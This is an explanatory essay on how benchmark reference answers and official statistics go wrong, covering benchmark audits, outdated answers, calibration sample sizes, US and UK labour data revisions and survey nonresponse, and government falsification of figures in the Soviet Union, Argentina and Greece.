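Few auditors can check every answer, so they usually start where models disagree with the reference answer. This is a useful way to find possible errors, but most of the flagged answers may be correct. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks and flagged 1,140 questions on which most models disagreed with the reference answer. An automatic checker with a search tool examined 998 of them and found 238 reference answers wrong and 653 right.

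Land and Bikel detect wrong reference answers by checking which models disagree with them. Stronger models should match the reference answer to a hard question more often than weaker ones do, so if they match it less often, the reference is probably wrong. The researchers applied this test to the answers of 114 models on seven benchmarks. GPT-5.4, drawing on the opinions of several other models, judged 95 percent of the 200 most suspicious reference answers to be wrong.

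Checking only disagreements also cannot reveal an error that the model shares with the reference. An auditor who rechecks every answer on which Model B disagreed with the benchmark will find wrong references on only the 2 percent of questions where B did not repeat the error. If B was right on all of these, its corrected score rises from 89 to 91 percent, even though its true accuracy is 83 percent. Rechecking Model A's disagreements would uncover all the wrong references. An audit therefore works better with several models that make different mistakes, and better still if it includes a random sample of undisputed answers.

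### Answers that used to be right

In 2023, the benchmark SelfAware gave China as the world's most populous country. India has since overtaken it, so a model that answers "India" now loses a point. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, tried to measure how common this is. They took the time-sensitive questions from five popular benchmarks, searched the web for the current answers, and compared these with the reference answers and with the answers of eight models. They used two main measures:

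drift score = questions whose reference answer differs from the current one ÷ all time-sensitive questions

misleading rate = questions on which the model gives the current answer but the reference differs ÷ all time-sensitive questions

The first measures how outdated the benchmark is, and the second how often this costs a particular model a point it deserved.

| Benchmark | Released | Drift score | Misleading rate across the eight models |
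|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2017 | 37% | 9–20% |
| BoolQ | 2019 | 64% | 8–17% |
| Natural Questions | 2019 | 24% | 10–24% |
| TruthfulQA | 2022 | 37% | 8–23% |
| SelfAware | 2023 | 28% | 11–22% |

These figures are as of July 2025. They cover only time-sensitive questions, so a smaller share of each full benchmark is outdated. The eight models were also small and are now old. Seven had 3 to 14 billion parameters, and the eighth was GPT-4o-mini, a low-cost OpenAI model from 2024.

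People reviewed 105 of the current answers the search produced and found that about 90 percent accurately reflected the evidence. If the other tenth were all wrong, a drift score could be off by about 10 points in either direction. BoolQ's questions have yes-or-no answers, so even replacing the current answers with coin tosses would produce a drift score of only about 50 percent. That makes its score of 64 percent hard to believe, and some of it may come from the way the researchers matched answers.

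GPT-4o-mini's results also look suspicious. On Natural Questions its misleading rate almost equals the drift score, which would mean it knew the current answer to nearly every outdated question. A low-cost model from 2024 is unlikely to have known that much about July 2025. But GPT-4o-mini also extracted the "current" answers from the search results, so the study may have partly compared the model with itself. The study gives convincing evidence that many reference answers are outdated, but its exact percentages are doubtful.

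A test can also supply outdated evidence. BoolQ includes a passage with each question, and when the researchers showed models these passages, the models' answers moved towards the old reference answers. Whether that is a mistake depends on the purpose of the test. A model that is supposed to answer from the passage should follow it, but the result is weak evidence of whether the model knows the current facts.

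### Dating the answer

One solution is to leave out facts that may change, as the FACTS suite does. Another is to date each reference answer. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) does this for 1,913 claims that chatbots made when answering 85 questions about misleading information on Japanese social media. One claim was that calling an ambulance in Japan normally costs money. The benchmark labels it false as of 15 February 2026, which will remain correct even if Japan later introduces a charge.

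An undated label gives the answer as of the day the annotator searched, and the model under test cannot determine which day that was. This affects the 46 percent of the benchmark's questions whose answers can change. Giving models the date changed the scores of some but not others.

Niwa and colleagues also restricted the evidence to 1,397 websites that an outside institution had vetted in some way, such as government and established newspaper sites. Annotators used the site of Japan's health ministry more than any other. Checking cost about $7.50 per claim, or roughly $14,000 for the whole set. An answer tied to a specific date doesn't need correcting when the world changes, but testing current knowledge means paying for new answers.

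Official statistics need two dates, one for the period they cover and one for the version of the figure. If a reference answer for Norland's growth gives the quarter but not the version, a grader can't tell whether the first estimate or the revised one counts as correct.

### Letting models dispute the reference

Reference answers can be wrong even when experts write them. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked specialists with PhD-level training to check claims in long AI-written research reports about their own fields. The researchers hid some claims with known answers among the others, and the specialists judged only 60.8 percent of the hidden claims correctly.

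That figure shows that experts often accept a plausible false statement in a long report, but it is not a good estimate of how often they are wrong in general. The researchers made 120 of the 143 hidden claims in the final test set by taking real sentences from the reports and inserting an error, such as reversing cause and effect. Someone who rejected every claim would therefore have scored 84 percent.

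The researchers then used a procedure they call audit-then-score:

1. A model checks each claim, and wherever it disagrees with the current reference answer, it has to submit evidence and a written argument.
2. An auditor compares this with the argument for the current answer and keeps whichever is stronger.
3. The researchers update the benchmark, and only then score the model.

The same experts acted as auditors for three rounds, each time with a stronger model. Their accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 80.4, then 85.3 and finally 90.9 percent. Part of the gain may come from having looked at the same claims four times. But in the first round of auditing, the experts corrected most of their own mistakes on claims the model had got right, and a wrong model answer misled them on only 2.8 percent of the claims. They did better than the freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' study, whose research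 made them more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers. The experts knew the subject, had already formed their own view, and had two written arguments to compare.

Audit-then-score, like other methods that check only disagreements, misses errors that the expert and the model share. Both the expert and the first model were wrong on 11.2 percent of the hidden claims, and the first round of auditing corrected none of these errors. They could be corrected only after a better model gave a different answer.

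Building the benchmark, which has 944 claims from 20 reports, took more than 400 hours of expert work, or at least 25 minutes per claim. On the test portion, the initial labelling took about 66 percent of the experts' time and the three rounds of auditing took 21, 8 and 6 percent, so checking and correcting the answers added about half again to the time spent producing them. The later rounds took less time because fewer claims were in dispute.

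Huang and colleagues plan to have AI models do most future auditing. They warn that repeated updates could gradually fit the benchmark to the reasoning style and search methods of the models that challenge and audit it. Models that resemble the auditors would then have a higher *s* in the formula, and would score well partly because they make the same mistakes as the auditors. To guard against this, human experts will recheck the benchmark whenever updates have changed more than 5 percent of its verdicts. The hidden claims also offer some protection, but mostly against the kinds of error the researchers thought to insert.

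### Why rare errors are expensive to measure

Even with perfect reference answers, testing a good model takes many questions. Suppose a chatbot says it is 99 percent sure of each answer but is right only 98 percent of the time. The chance that 50 answers will all be right is 36 percent, compared with 61 percent if its confidence were justified, so a perfect score does little to distinguish the two cases. A sample of 5,000 would contain about 100 errors instead of the 50 expected at 99 percent accuracy, and the difference would be obvious.

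*The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026) turns this into a general result about *calibration error*, the gap between a model's stated confidence and its actual accuracy. If a model gets a share ε of answers wrong and the checker has *m* labelled answers, the checker can detect serious miscalibration only when *m* × ε, the expected number of errors in the sample, is about 1 or more.

Measuring the size of the gap takes far more data. The smallest measurement error any method can guarantee is roughly proportional to (*L*ε/*m*)^(1/3), where ε is the model's error rate, *m* is the number of labelled answers, and *L* limits how sharply the gap can change as the model's confidence changes. Measuring the gap to a precision comparable with the error rate therefore takes around *L*/ε² labelled answers. If *L* is 1 and constants are ignored, that means about 100 for a model that is wrong 10 percent of the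 time and 10,000 for one that is wrong 1 percent of the time.

Measuring plain accuracy takes fewer answers. By the standard formula for sampling error, estimating an error rate to within half its value takes about 150 answers if the rate is 10 percent and 1,600 if it is 1 percent. This can still be more questions than a benchmark has. Wang calculates that a gap of 5.7 points between two models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, is too small to distinguish from chance.

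For a fixed number of labels, the absolute uncertainty gets smaller as the model improves, so Wang's summary of the result, "better models are harder to audit", is true only relative to the size of the models' errors. The cube-root result describes the worst case, and assumes that calibration changes smoothly with confidence and that the checker samples answers passively. A checker who can choose which confidence levels to test needs far fewer labels.

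Wang also proves that no method can guarantee a good estimate of calibration without true labels, however many times a model evaluates itself or another model. This too is a worst-case result, so AI judges may still be useful in practice, but it shows that someone has to test them against known answers before relying on them.

Calculations of sampling error treat the reference answers as correct. Adding questions reduces the effect of chance, but it doesn't reduce the effect of wrong reference answers if the new answers come from the same source. If 2 percent of the reference answers are wrong and a model never repeats those errors, a true error rate of 1 percent will look like about 3 percent, whether the test has a thousand questions or a million. Rechecking the existing reference answers would then improve the measurement more than writing new questions.

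## How official statistics are made and how they lose accuracy

Statistical offices, like the makers of a benchmark, can't correct an error that all their answers share by collecting more answers. If some people never reply to surveys, for example, a larger survey will still miss them. To find such an error, an office needs to compare the survey with a fuller record. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), for instance, uses unemployment insurance records each year to correct its monthly count of jobs.

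### From payroll reports to a jobs figure

In early December 2026, BLS estimated that US employers had cut 6,000 jobs in November. The estimate starts with a survey of about 119,000 businesses and government agencies with some 622,000 worksites, according to Manning and Mance of BLS in *Recent Developments in Current Employment Statistics*. Each employer reports how many people were on its payroll in the pay period that included the 12th of the month. BLS has 9 to 16 days to collect the reports before it starts on the first estimate. Some employers miss the deadline because their pay period has not ended, and in most states responding is voluntary.

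The sample covers only about a quarter of payroll jobs, so BLS has to estimate the rest. The Federal Reserve economist Decker (2026) explains in *Measuring Payroll Employment* that, for each industry, BLS calculates how much employment grew at the employers that reported in both the current month and the previous one. It then applies that growth rate to the previous month's estimate for the whole industry.

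Suppose an industry had an estimated 1,000,000 jobs in October. The employers that reported for both months had 50,000 workers in October and 50,100 in November, a rise of 0.2 percent. Applying that rate to the whole industry gives an estimate of 1,002,000 jobs in November.

This leaves out new businesses, which take at least a year to enter the survey. It also misses closures, because a business that has shut down is unlikely to reply. BLS first treats employers that stop replying as if they had grown at the same rate as the others, which in effect lets jobs at new businesses offset those lost at closed ones. New businesses have usually created more jobs than this allows for, so BLS adds a forecast based on about five years of earlier records. If the forecast for the imaginary industry is 300 jobs, its estimated gain in November is 2,300. In the year to March 2025, forecasts like this made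 up more than 70 percent of the private-sector job gains in BLS's monthly releases.

BLS then removes the usual seasonal changes, such as ski resorts hiring for the winter, and publishes the result. It revises the figure as more information arrives. The percentages below are averages for 2024 from the Congressional Research Service's *Current Employment Survey Monthly Revisions* (2025).

| Estimate | When BLS publishes it | What it uses |
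|---|---|---|
| First | Usually the first Friday of the next month | Reports from 60.4% of participating employers |
| Second | One month later | Reports from 89% |
| Third | Two months after the first | Reports from 90.9% |
| Yearly benchmark | February, for March of the previous year | Unemployment insurance records covering nearly all jobs |

In the yearly benchmark, BLS replaces its estimate for March with a near-complete count and spreads the difference evenly over the preceding 11 months. The Congressional Research Service's *Current Employment Survey Benchmark Revisions* (2025) reports that BLS removed 598,000 jobs, or 0.4 percent of the total, for March 2024, after first estimating that it would remove 818,000. This lowered job growth in each month of the preceding year by about 50,000, although BLS had no new information about any individual month. The method assumes that errors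 build up at a steady rate, which a BLS researcher whom Decker quotes admits is "almost certainly wrong". The total for March 2024 is therefore more reliable than the figure for any single month before it.

On the usual timetable, November 2026 will get its own correction in February 2028, as part of the benchmark for March 2027.

### Why a revision is usually a repair

Since 2003, the third estimate has differed from the first by an average of 51,000 jobs, more than eight times the loss first reported for November 2026. The first estimate is therefore very weak evidence that employment fell that month.

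Revisions look large because the headline figure is a small difference between two large numbers. Suppose late reports raise the number of workers covered in the imaginary industry to 80,000 in October and 80,080 in November. The growth rate then falls to 0.1 percent and the gain to 1,300 jobs. This revision cuts the gain by more than 40 percent, although it changes the estimated level of employment by only a tenth of a percent.

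The people who make the figures regard revision as a strength, because each new version uses more information than the last. An office could avoid revisions by waiting for every report, which would make the figures late, or by ignoring late reports, which would leave known errors in place. BLS never corrects the unemployment rate against a fuller count, because no such count exists. Decker rightly says that this lack of correction is not an advantage.

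In the past, when employers sent their reports by post, only about half the data arrived in time for the first estimate, so BLS also had to make large revisions in the following months.

Revisions are more worrying when they keep going in the same direction, since that suggests a persistent fault in the method. Upward and downward monthly revisions since 2003 nearly cancel out, averaging an increase of 9,000 jobs. But Decker finds that they have tended downward in recent years. They have also grown, from an average of 0.028 percent of private employment in 2015–2019 to 0.065 percent in 2020–2025. The yearly correction for March 2025 was the largest since 2009.

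By most standards, the employment figures are still accurate. Over the past 20 years, the yearly correction has rarely exceeded 0.5 percent of private employment and has never reached 1 percent. Revisions to GDP have been more than twice as large on average.

The causes of the large corrections have changed. Errors in forecasting the effect of new and closed businesses accounted for an average of 82 percent of the correction in 2009, 2010 and 2012, but only 34 percent in 2022, 2024 and 2025. Most of the remainder in the later years probably came from employers whose reports did not match their insurance records, and from differences between employers that answered the survey and those that did not, which suggests that the survey itself has become less accurate.

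### When the people who answer are different

The *response rate* is the share of people or businesses sampled for a survey who answer it. Call it *r*. The true average for everyone sampled is *r* times the average among those who answer, plus (1 − *r*) times the average among those who don't. A survey measures only the first group, so its error is:

bias = (1 − *r*) × (average among those who answer − average among those who do not)

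Suppose unemployment is 4 percent among people who answer a survey and 6 percent among people who don't. If 60 percent answer, the survey shows 4 percent when the true rate is 4.8 percent, a bias of 0.4 × (4 − 6), or −0.8 points. If only 20 percent answer, the true rate is 5.6 percent and the bias is −1.6 points.

If people who answer the survey and people who don't have the same unemployment rate, the bias is zero however few people answer. A low response would still widen the margin of error, but the statistical office could fix that by inviting more people. If the rates differ, inviting more people does not reduce the bias as long as the same kinds of people keep refusing.

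The office knows *r* but not the average among people it never interviewed. It can partly compensate by weighting, for example by counting each young person's answers twice if young people answer half as often as older people. This removes the bias only if the young people who answer are like those who don't. Even among 25-year-olds of the same sex and region, those without a job may be more likely to be at home when the interviewer calls.

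A constant bias does little harm to comparisons over time. If a survey always puts unemployment 0.8 points too low, it still measures the change from one month to the next correctly. But if the bias grows from 0.8 to 1.6 points, the survey will show unemployment falling by 0.8 points when it has not changed.

### Response, budgets and staff in the United States

The response rate of the US payroll survey fell from about 58 percent before 2020 to 43 percent in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service. The 90.9 percent in the table is higher because it leaves out employers that refused to take part or had not reported for months. The 43 percent figure is the relevant one for judging how well the survey represents American employers.

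Even a small difference between the two groups matters at that level. Non-response would explain the whole correction for March 2024 if employers that answered had grown only about 0.7 percentage points faster over the year than those that didn't (0.57 × 0.7 = 0.4). This calculation is rough because the response rate doesn't account for employers' size.

Manning and Mance attribute part of the survey's difficulty to a growing reluctance to answer surveys of any kind. Critics put more emphasis on funding. According to *Importance of the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics*, BLS's budget stayed flat in cash terms from 2009, which left it $90 million, or 15 percent, short of what it needed by fiscal year 2018. *Consequences of austerity*, published in September 2026 by the left-leaning Economic Policy Institute, argues that 15 years of underinvestment are a key reason the United States lost its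 lead in official statistics, and that the Trump administration has accelerated the cuts. It acknowledges that response to one of the main surveys was already falling.

BLS has also lost many experienced people. *The Nation's Data at Risk* (American Statistical Association, 2025) reported that 13 of the bureau's 36 leadership posts were vacant, including that of the commissioner, whom President Trump had dismissed in August 2025. Three of the five posts in the office responsible for employment and unemployment statistics were also empty. In July 2026, *Staffing cuts are leaving federal statistical agencies stretched thin* (Heckman, 2026) reported experts' warnings that BLS and the Census Bureau would need time to replace the lost expertise. In August, the senior Democrat on the House committee responsible for labour called for a hearing on the staff losses and vacancies.

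Some of the damage to official statistics is easy to see. In 2025 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) announced that it would drop about 350 producer price indices, which track what businesses charge for their products. The Daily Upside's *Is US economic data getting shakier* reported that BLS also suspended or reduced data collection in places including Lincoln, Nebraska, and Buffalo, New York, saying it could no longer afford it. According to the American Statistical Association, BLS had warned in 2024 that it would have to interview fewer households for the unemployment rate, but Congress provided enough money to prevent this.

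It is harder to show that the cuts have made the main jobs figure less accurate. The budget had been losing value for a decade before 2020, but response rates fell mostly after that, so money alone doesn't explain the timing. But the latest yearly correction covers only the period to March 2025, before most of the recent staff losses, so it would not yet reflect any harm from them.

### How the UK lost its unemployment figures

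The UK's unemployment rate comes from the Labour Force Survey, which the Office for National Statistics (ONS) runs. ONS selects households at random, and before the pandemic it sent interviewers to their homes. According to *We don’t know how many people are unemployed*, by the Labour MP Chris Curtis (2026), more than eight in ten of the selected households took part in the early 1990s. By 2019 fewer than six in ten did. During the pandemic ONS replaced most visits with telephone calls, and by 2021 about 30 percent of households took part in the first round of interviews.

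ONS enlarged the survey with a "COVID boost" to make up for the missing answers. According to Devereux (2025), *Independent Review by Sir Robert Devereux KCB, June 2025*, ONS had underspent its 2021–22 budget and, to avoid doing so again, let some departments spend faster than their 2022–23 budgets allowed. They spent so much that ONS had to cut budgets across the organisation during the year, including those of household surveys, which had not been allowed to overspend. This left ONS short of interviewers, so it ended the boost. The survey failed almost at once, and ONS suspended the figures in October 2023.

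At the lowest point, about 14,000 households in Great Britain took part in the survey. The statistics regulator withdrew the survey's official accreditation. ONS later resumed publication but doesn't intend to seek accreditation for the old survey again.

Three years later, ONS estimated the survey's errors by linking people's answers to the payroll records that employers send to the tax authority (McKeown and Ayoubkhani, 2026, *Building a clearer picture of the labour market*). ONS found that the survey had too few employees in 2019, too many between mid-2020 and the end of 2021, and too few again later. Reweighting the answers to match the tax records raised the estimated employment rate for early 2024 by 0.8 percentage points.

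If a chatbot had said in early 2024 that UK employment had recovered more strongly than the official rate showed, its claim would therefore have been marked wrong, even though it was probably true. The claim might still be marked wrong today, because ONS calls the research a proof of concept and has not revised the official figures.

The reweighting changed the unemployment rate much less. This may mean the rate was fairly accurate, since a survey with a low response rate can be biased on one question and not on another. But payroll records do not show whether someone without a job is looking for one, so they are a poor test of the unemployment rate.

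ONS had already started on a replacement, the Transformed Labour Force Survey, which asks people to answer online first and follows up by telephone or in person. ONS has run the two surveys side by side since February 2022. In April 2026 the Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR) found in its *Update report Labour Force Survey Transformation* that ONS had fully met four of OSR's twelve recommendations and partly met the other eight.

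ONS had hoped to switch to the new survey in November 2026, but an assessment in July found that it was not ready. McKeown and Lambert (2026), in *The road ahead for the Transformed Labour Force Survey*, write that ONS will fully assess it again in July 2027 and, if that goes well, switch in November 2027. The delay is also affecting quality, because running both surveys stretches ONS's resources. Earlier in 2026, ONS had too few telephone interviewers for the old survey. The shortage had a minimal effect on the headline figures and a small but noticeable effect on estimates of hours worked.

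In November 2026 the official unemployment rate was down to 4.6 percent. Curtis reports that over the same three months, the number of people claiming unemployment-related benefits rose and employers' payrolls shrank by 32,000. These measures can legitimately move in different directions, but after three years of problems, it is difficult to tell whether they really diverged or the survey was wrong.

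### Money, management and public willingness

Devereux concluded that most of the well-known problems with ONS's economic statistics were "the consequence of ONS's own performance". ONS's leaders had preferred new projects to the routine work of producing core statistics, and had been reluctant to hear bad news. Staff who gave warnings were accused of lacking accountability. Devereux recommended that, at least for a time, different people should run ONS and serve as National Statistician, the country's chief adviser on statistics. The government accepted this in July 2025.

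A parliamentary committee went further in September 2026. UK Parliament's *ONS on path to improve reputation but must learn from past failures* (2026) reports that it found a "toxic culture" at the top of ONS, and criticised the board of the UK Statistics Authority, which oversees ONS, and the Cabinet Office for failing to act. During the inquiry both the chair of the board and the National Statistician stepped down. (The National Statistician, Sir Ian Diamond, retired because of ill health, according to Devereux.)

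In replies on 20 November, the authority accepted the findings in full and agreed that culture had been a significant factor, and the Cabinet Office largely agreed with the committee, according to UK Parliament's *UK Statistics Authority accepts Committee findings in full* (2026). The authority also acknowledged that fewer people were answering household surveys and that slow progress on sharing data between departments had held it back.

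Diamond blamed a lack of money. According to Beyond the Vote, a website that summarises evidence to Parliament, he said ONS was underfunded for what the government expected of it and that the Treasury reserved much of its money for particular projects. Some evidence supports this. The 2021 settlement set aside £178 million for a data-linking service that few government analysts outside ONS now use, while the teams producing core statistics were short of money. But ONS had helped to choose what to ask for, and it underspent its total budget the year before the cuts. It seems ONS had enough money to keep the boost but spent it elsewhere.

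Curtis thinks the debate about management has drawn attention away from a more basic problem, which is that people are harder to reach and more likely to refuse. The timing supports this view, because response had fallen by more than 20 percentage points before the pandemic, and so before the budget decisions that Devereux criticises. Response has also fallen in surveys that ONS does not run, including many other countries' household surveys and surveys of American employers.

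The most plausible explanation for the survey's collapse in October 2023 is that decades of falling response had made it fragile, and management then removed the extra interviews that were keeping it going. Unwillingness to answer doesn't explain why the collapse came a few months after ONS cut its capacity to interview people, or why the survey later recovered. ONS has taken steps since late 2023 to raise response and enlarge the sample, and the gap between the survey and the tax records became much smaller during 2025. ONS says it still needs to find out why the gap shrank, but the public is unlikely to have simply become more cooperative.

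### Using existing records instead

If people won't answer surveys, a statistical office can use existing records instead. Employers have to report wages to the tax authority, so tax records cover nearly all employees. ONS now recommends these records over its own survey for measuring changes in employment. It also bases its migration estimates almost entirely on administrative records, and in early 2026 it began using data from shop scanners to measure consumer prices.

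Australia published weekly job figures from its tax system between January 2020 and March 2025, then stopped in order to build the data into one of its main monthly indicators. Decker suggests the United States could do something similar with the tax employers withhold from wages. It could also use a national register of newly hired workers, which might reveal new businesses much sooner than the survey, which takes a year or more.

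Private companies have useful data too. Decker estimates that three large payroll firms handle between a quarter and a third of private-sector payrolls in the United States. Federal Reserve researchers built job indexes from one such firm's records and found the indexes helped track rapid changes in employment during the pandemic and predict BLS's yearly corrections.

These sources have their own selection bias. A payroll company's customers, for example, are not a random sample of employers. Weighting can correct for their industry, size and location, but not for whatever else led them to hire that company. More data wouldn't remove this bias, just as inviting more people to a survey doesn't remove non-response bias.

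Another drawback is that officials and companies design their records for their own purposes. Neither payroll records nor lists of benefit claimants can identify the unemployed, and tax records for employees leave out the self-employed. A statistical office that gave up its household survey would count employees more reliably but could no longer produce an unemployment rate as it is now defined.

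The office would also depend on organisations it doesn't control. Devereux lists mistakes in transport department and tax authority data that got into ONS's price and trade statistics, and late data from one business that affected its earnings figures. A private supplier could raise its price or stop collecting the data. Brookings' *Is the credibility of US government data at risk* (2025) argues that private data cannot replace the federal system, which measures the economy as a whole. Decker, who is more enthusiastic about private data, wants BLS to have the underlying records of several companies, so that BLS staff can choose the methods and apply them consistently.

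US and UK experience both favour combining the sources over replacing one with another. The yearly correction lets BLS rely on a survey that fewer than half of its chosen employers answer. ONS could measure the bias in its employment rate because it had its own interviews, separate from the tax authority's records. If it had calculated employment from tax records alone, a mistake in those records would have been much harder to find.

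## How governments falsify, suppress or discredit statistics

A second set of records can expose tampering as well as honest mistakes, so governments that tamper with a statistic often also attack the people who keep the other records.

A government can alter a figure, withhold it or stop collecting it, punish the people who produced it, or call an accurate figure false. Suppose prices in Norland rise 20 percent in a year and a chatbot correctly reports this. The table shows how each act would affect someone who checks the chatbot against official sources.

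| What the government does | What the checker finds | Probable verdict on the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Alters the figure | An official inflation rate of 8% | Wrong |
| Withholds the figure or ends the series | No figure, or one from an earlier year | Unverifiable, or wrong |
| Punishes the statistician | The correct figure this year, perhaps a false one next year | Right, for now |
| Calls the figure false | A rate of 20%, and a minister's statement that it is fake | Depends on which source the checker believes |

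An altered figure is the hardest to notice, because a checker who finds a number where one should be has no obvious reason to look further. A missing figure is easier to notice, but it doesn't prove bad intent. For example, the US unemployment rate for October 2025 is missing because of a government shutdown.

### The Soviet census of 1937

In January 1934 Stalin told a Communist Party congress that the Soviet population had reached 168 million. A census on 6 January 1937 found only 162 million people. Millions had died in the famine of 1932–33, which the government denied. More than half of adults also told the census-takers that they were religious, after years of official campaigns against religion.

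Over the next two years the government did all four things in the table. The secret police arrested the leading statisticians, and the state executed Ivan Kraval, who headed the statistical administration, and Olimpiy Kvitkin, who had run the census. In September 1937 the government declared that the organisers had grossly violated the principles of statistics, and it kept the results secret. It held another census in January 1939 and published a population of 170.6 million, which demographers later estimated to be two to three million too high.

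For about half a century, official Soviet statistics gave an inflated population figure for 1939 and no census result for 1937. They seemed to contradict claims that famine had killed millions. But the 1937 tables survived in the archives, and historians began publishing them around 1990. Demographers who examined them concluded that the census had missed relatively few people.

### Argentina's price index

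In early 2007 Argentina's government removed Graciela Bevacqua, who ran the consumer price index at INDEC, the national statistical institute. Official inflation then fell far below the estimates of private economists and some provincial statistical offices.

Alberto Cavallo, then a doctoral student at Harvard, checked the official index against prices from supermarket websites. His software recorded the price of each product every day. He calculated how much each price had changed, averaged the changes within categories such as dairy products, and combined these averages, weighting each category by its share of household spending.

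Cavallo's *Online and Official Price Indexes* (2013) compares online price indexes with official ones in five countries between October 2007 and March 2011. In Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela, the online index roughly matched the official one. In Argentina, online prices rose by about 20 percent a year, while the official index rose by about 8 percent.

The results from the other four countries make this evidence convincing. Supermarket websites don't list rents or most services, so Cavallo's index could not replace a full one. But if these omissions had caused the gap in Argentina, similar gaps should have appeared in the other countries, and none did.

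A false price index also distorts other statistics that are adjusted for inflation with it. If an Argentine worker's pay rose by 15 percent while prices rose by 20 percent, that pay bought about 4 percent less (1.15 ÷ 1.20 = 0.96). Using the official inflation rate of 8 percent, it would seem to buy about 6 percent more. A chatbot that said Argentine workers were getting poorer could be right and still contradict official figures that INDEC had adjusted for inflation.

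In 2011 Argentina's government fined private economists for publishing their own inflation estimates. Opposition members of Congress, whose immunity protected them from fines, began publishing an average of the private estimates. On 1 February 2013 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) censured Argentina for failing to provide accurate data, the first time it had done this to any member. A new government took office in December 2015, suspended the official inflation index and introduced a new one in 2016. The IMF lifted the censure in November 2016.

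INDEC now warns readers to treat its statistics from January 2007 to December 2015 with reservations. The warning appears in INDEC's own publications, but a program that copies the numbers into a database may leave it out.

Cavallo, Guillermo Cruces and Ricardo Perez-Truglia found in *Learning from Potentially Biased Statistics* (2016) that Argentine households still used the false official inflation rate, though they didn't believe it. When it changed, they adjusted their expectations as if they were correcting for its bias. An AI fact-checker could do the same, but only if another source showed roughly how large the bias was.

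### Prosecuting a statistician in Greece

Greece had reported false deficit figures to the European Union for years before Andreas Georgiou took charge of its statistics. In October 2009 a new government announced that the year's deficit would be several times larger than its predecessor had forecast. A European Commission investigation then found that political pressure had affected the figures.

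Georgiou, who had spent two decades at the IMF, became head of Greece's new statistical authority in August 2010. That November he raised the estimate of the 2009 deficit from 13.6 to 15.4 percent of GDP. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, had repeatedly refused to vouch for Greek figures, but it accepted his without reservation.

Georgiou's accusers, who included a former member of the authority's board, said that he had inflated the deficit and so helped justify harsher austerity. Part of the increase did come from a technical choice to count loss-making public enterprises as part of the government. But EU rules set the test for including them, and Eurostat continued to accept the figures under his successors.

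Prosecutors charged Georgiou in 2013 with making the deficit look larger than it was, and courts dropped and reopened the case for years. The conviction that stood was for sending the figures to Eurostat without first putting them to a vote of the board. An Athens court gave him a suspended two-year sentence for this in 2017, and Greece's Supreme Court upheld the conviction in 2018. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that the proceedings had been unfair because the Supreme Court had not addressed his request to refer a question to the EU's Court of Justice.

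The prosecution did not change the deficit figure, so a chatbot that puts the 2009 deficit at about 15 percent of GDP will still pass a check. The harm is more likely to appear in later statistics, because statisticians who watched this case know that publishing an unwelcome number can lead to a decade in court, even if Eurostat accepts it.

### Comparing reported growth with light at night

Argentina and Greece could be unusual cases. Luis Martínez looked for a general pattern in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (2022). Satellites record how bright each country is at night, and countries usually get brighter as their economies grow. A government can easily change its published GDP figures but not the satellite measurements.

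Martínez compared night-time light with reported GDP in 184 countries between 1992 and 2013. He found that the more authoritarian a country was, the more GDP growth it reported for the same increase in light. This comparison does not assume that light measures GDP accurately. He estimated that the most authoritarian governments overstate yearly growth by about 35 percent, reporting 2.7 percent, for example, when true growth is 2 percent.

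Martínez found that the gap remained after he allowed for differences in economic structure, urbanisation and level of development. Such differences could create a gap without any lying. For example, an autocracy might build more mines and steelworks, which could raise GDP without adding as much light as new shops and homes. The gap was also larger where lying would be easier or more useful. It appeared in investment and government spending, for which statisticians depend heavily on the government's own information. It was absent in countries poor enough to qualify for the World Bank's cheapest loans, which a government could lose by reporting too much growth.

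Critics of this kind of research distrust the satellite images. John Gibson and colleagues showed in *Which Night Lights Data Should We Use in Economics, and Where?* (2021) that images from the older satellites, which Martínez used, were blurred and predicted GDP poorly outside cities. Blurring could make autocracies look dishonest if their growth took place in areas that the satellites measured badly, but it would not do so on its own.

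*China's GDP Growth May Be Understated* (2017), by Hunter Clark, Maxim Pinkovskiy and Xavier Sala-i-Martin, also used night lights, but argued that China's growth had probably been higher than its official figures showed. Martínez's result is good evidence that autocracies exaggerate growth on average, but it doesn't justify cutting every autocracy's published growth rate by a quarter.

### The dismissal of Erika McEntarfer

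On 1 August 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) reported that US employers had added only 73,000 jobs in July. It also lowered its estimates of job gains in May and June by a combined 258,000, to 19,000 and 14,000. That afternoon President Trump dismissed the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer. The Senate had confirmed her for a four-year term with 86 votes, including one from JD Vance, now vice president, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Firing BLS Commissioner Erika McEntarfer*. In News Sniffer's *Why Trump’s firing of the US jobs chief has economists worried*, the historian Thomas Stapleford said that no president had fired a BLS commissioner before.

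Trump wrote that BLS Commissioner McEntarfer had "faked the Jobs Numbers before the Election" to help Kamala Harris, and that the new figures were "RIGGED" to make Republicans and himself look bad. The American Statistical Association's *Press Coverage of Firing of BLS Commissioner McEntarfer, August–September 2025* (2025) reproduces the charge and notes that the 1884 law on the post lets a commissioner serve four years "unless sooner removed".

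Trump's charge that BLS faked job numbers to help Harris doesn't fit the dates. His main example was the overstatement of job growth by 818,000, but BLS itself announced that error on 21 August 2024, as Good Morning America pointed out. Someone trying to help Harris would be unlikely to have published such bad news 11 weeks before the election. The July 2025 figure also changed little at first, moving only from 73,000 to 72,000 by the third estimate, according to Semiotic's *The revision desk*, a guide to reading BLS data.

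McEntarfer would also have found it very hard to change the numbers. William Beach, whom Trump had appointed to the same post in his first term, said that hundreds of analysts build the estimates and about 40 people finalise them. The commissioner first sees them on the Wednesday before the Friday release. The economist Michael Strain quotes this account in an article in the American Statistical Association's *Statements Supporting Objective Official Statistics, August–November 2025* (2025).

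Tampering would probably leave traces. Erica Groshen, commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics under President Obama, gave an example in Marketplace's *Here's what could go wrong if the monthly jobs report is suspended* (2025). The Census Bureau publishes the household survey data separately, so a commissioner who falsified the unemployment rate would have to suppress those data too. Groshen said that a delayed report, resignations and whistleblowers would be warning signs.

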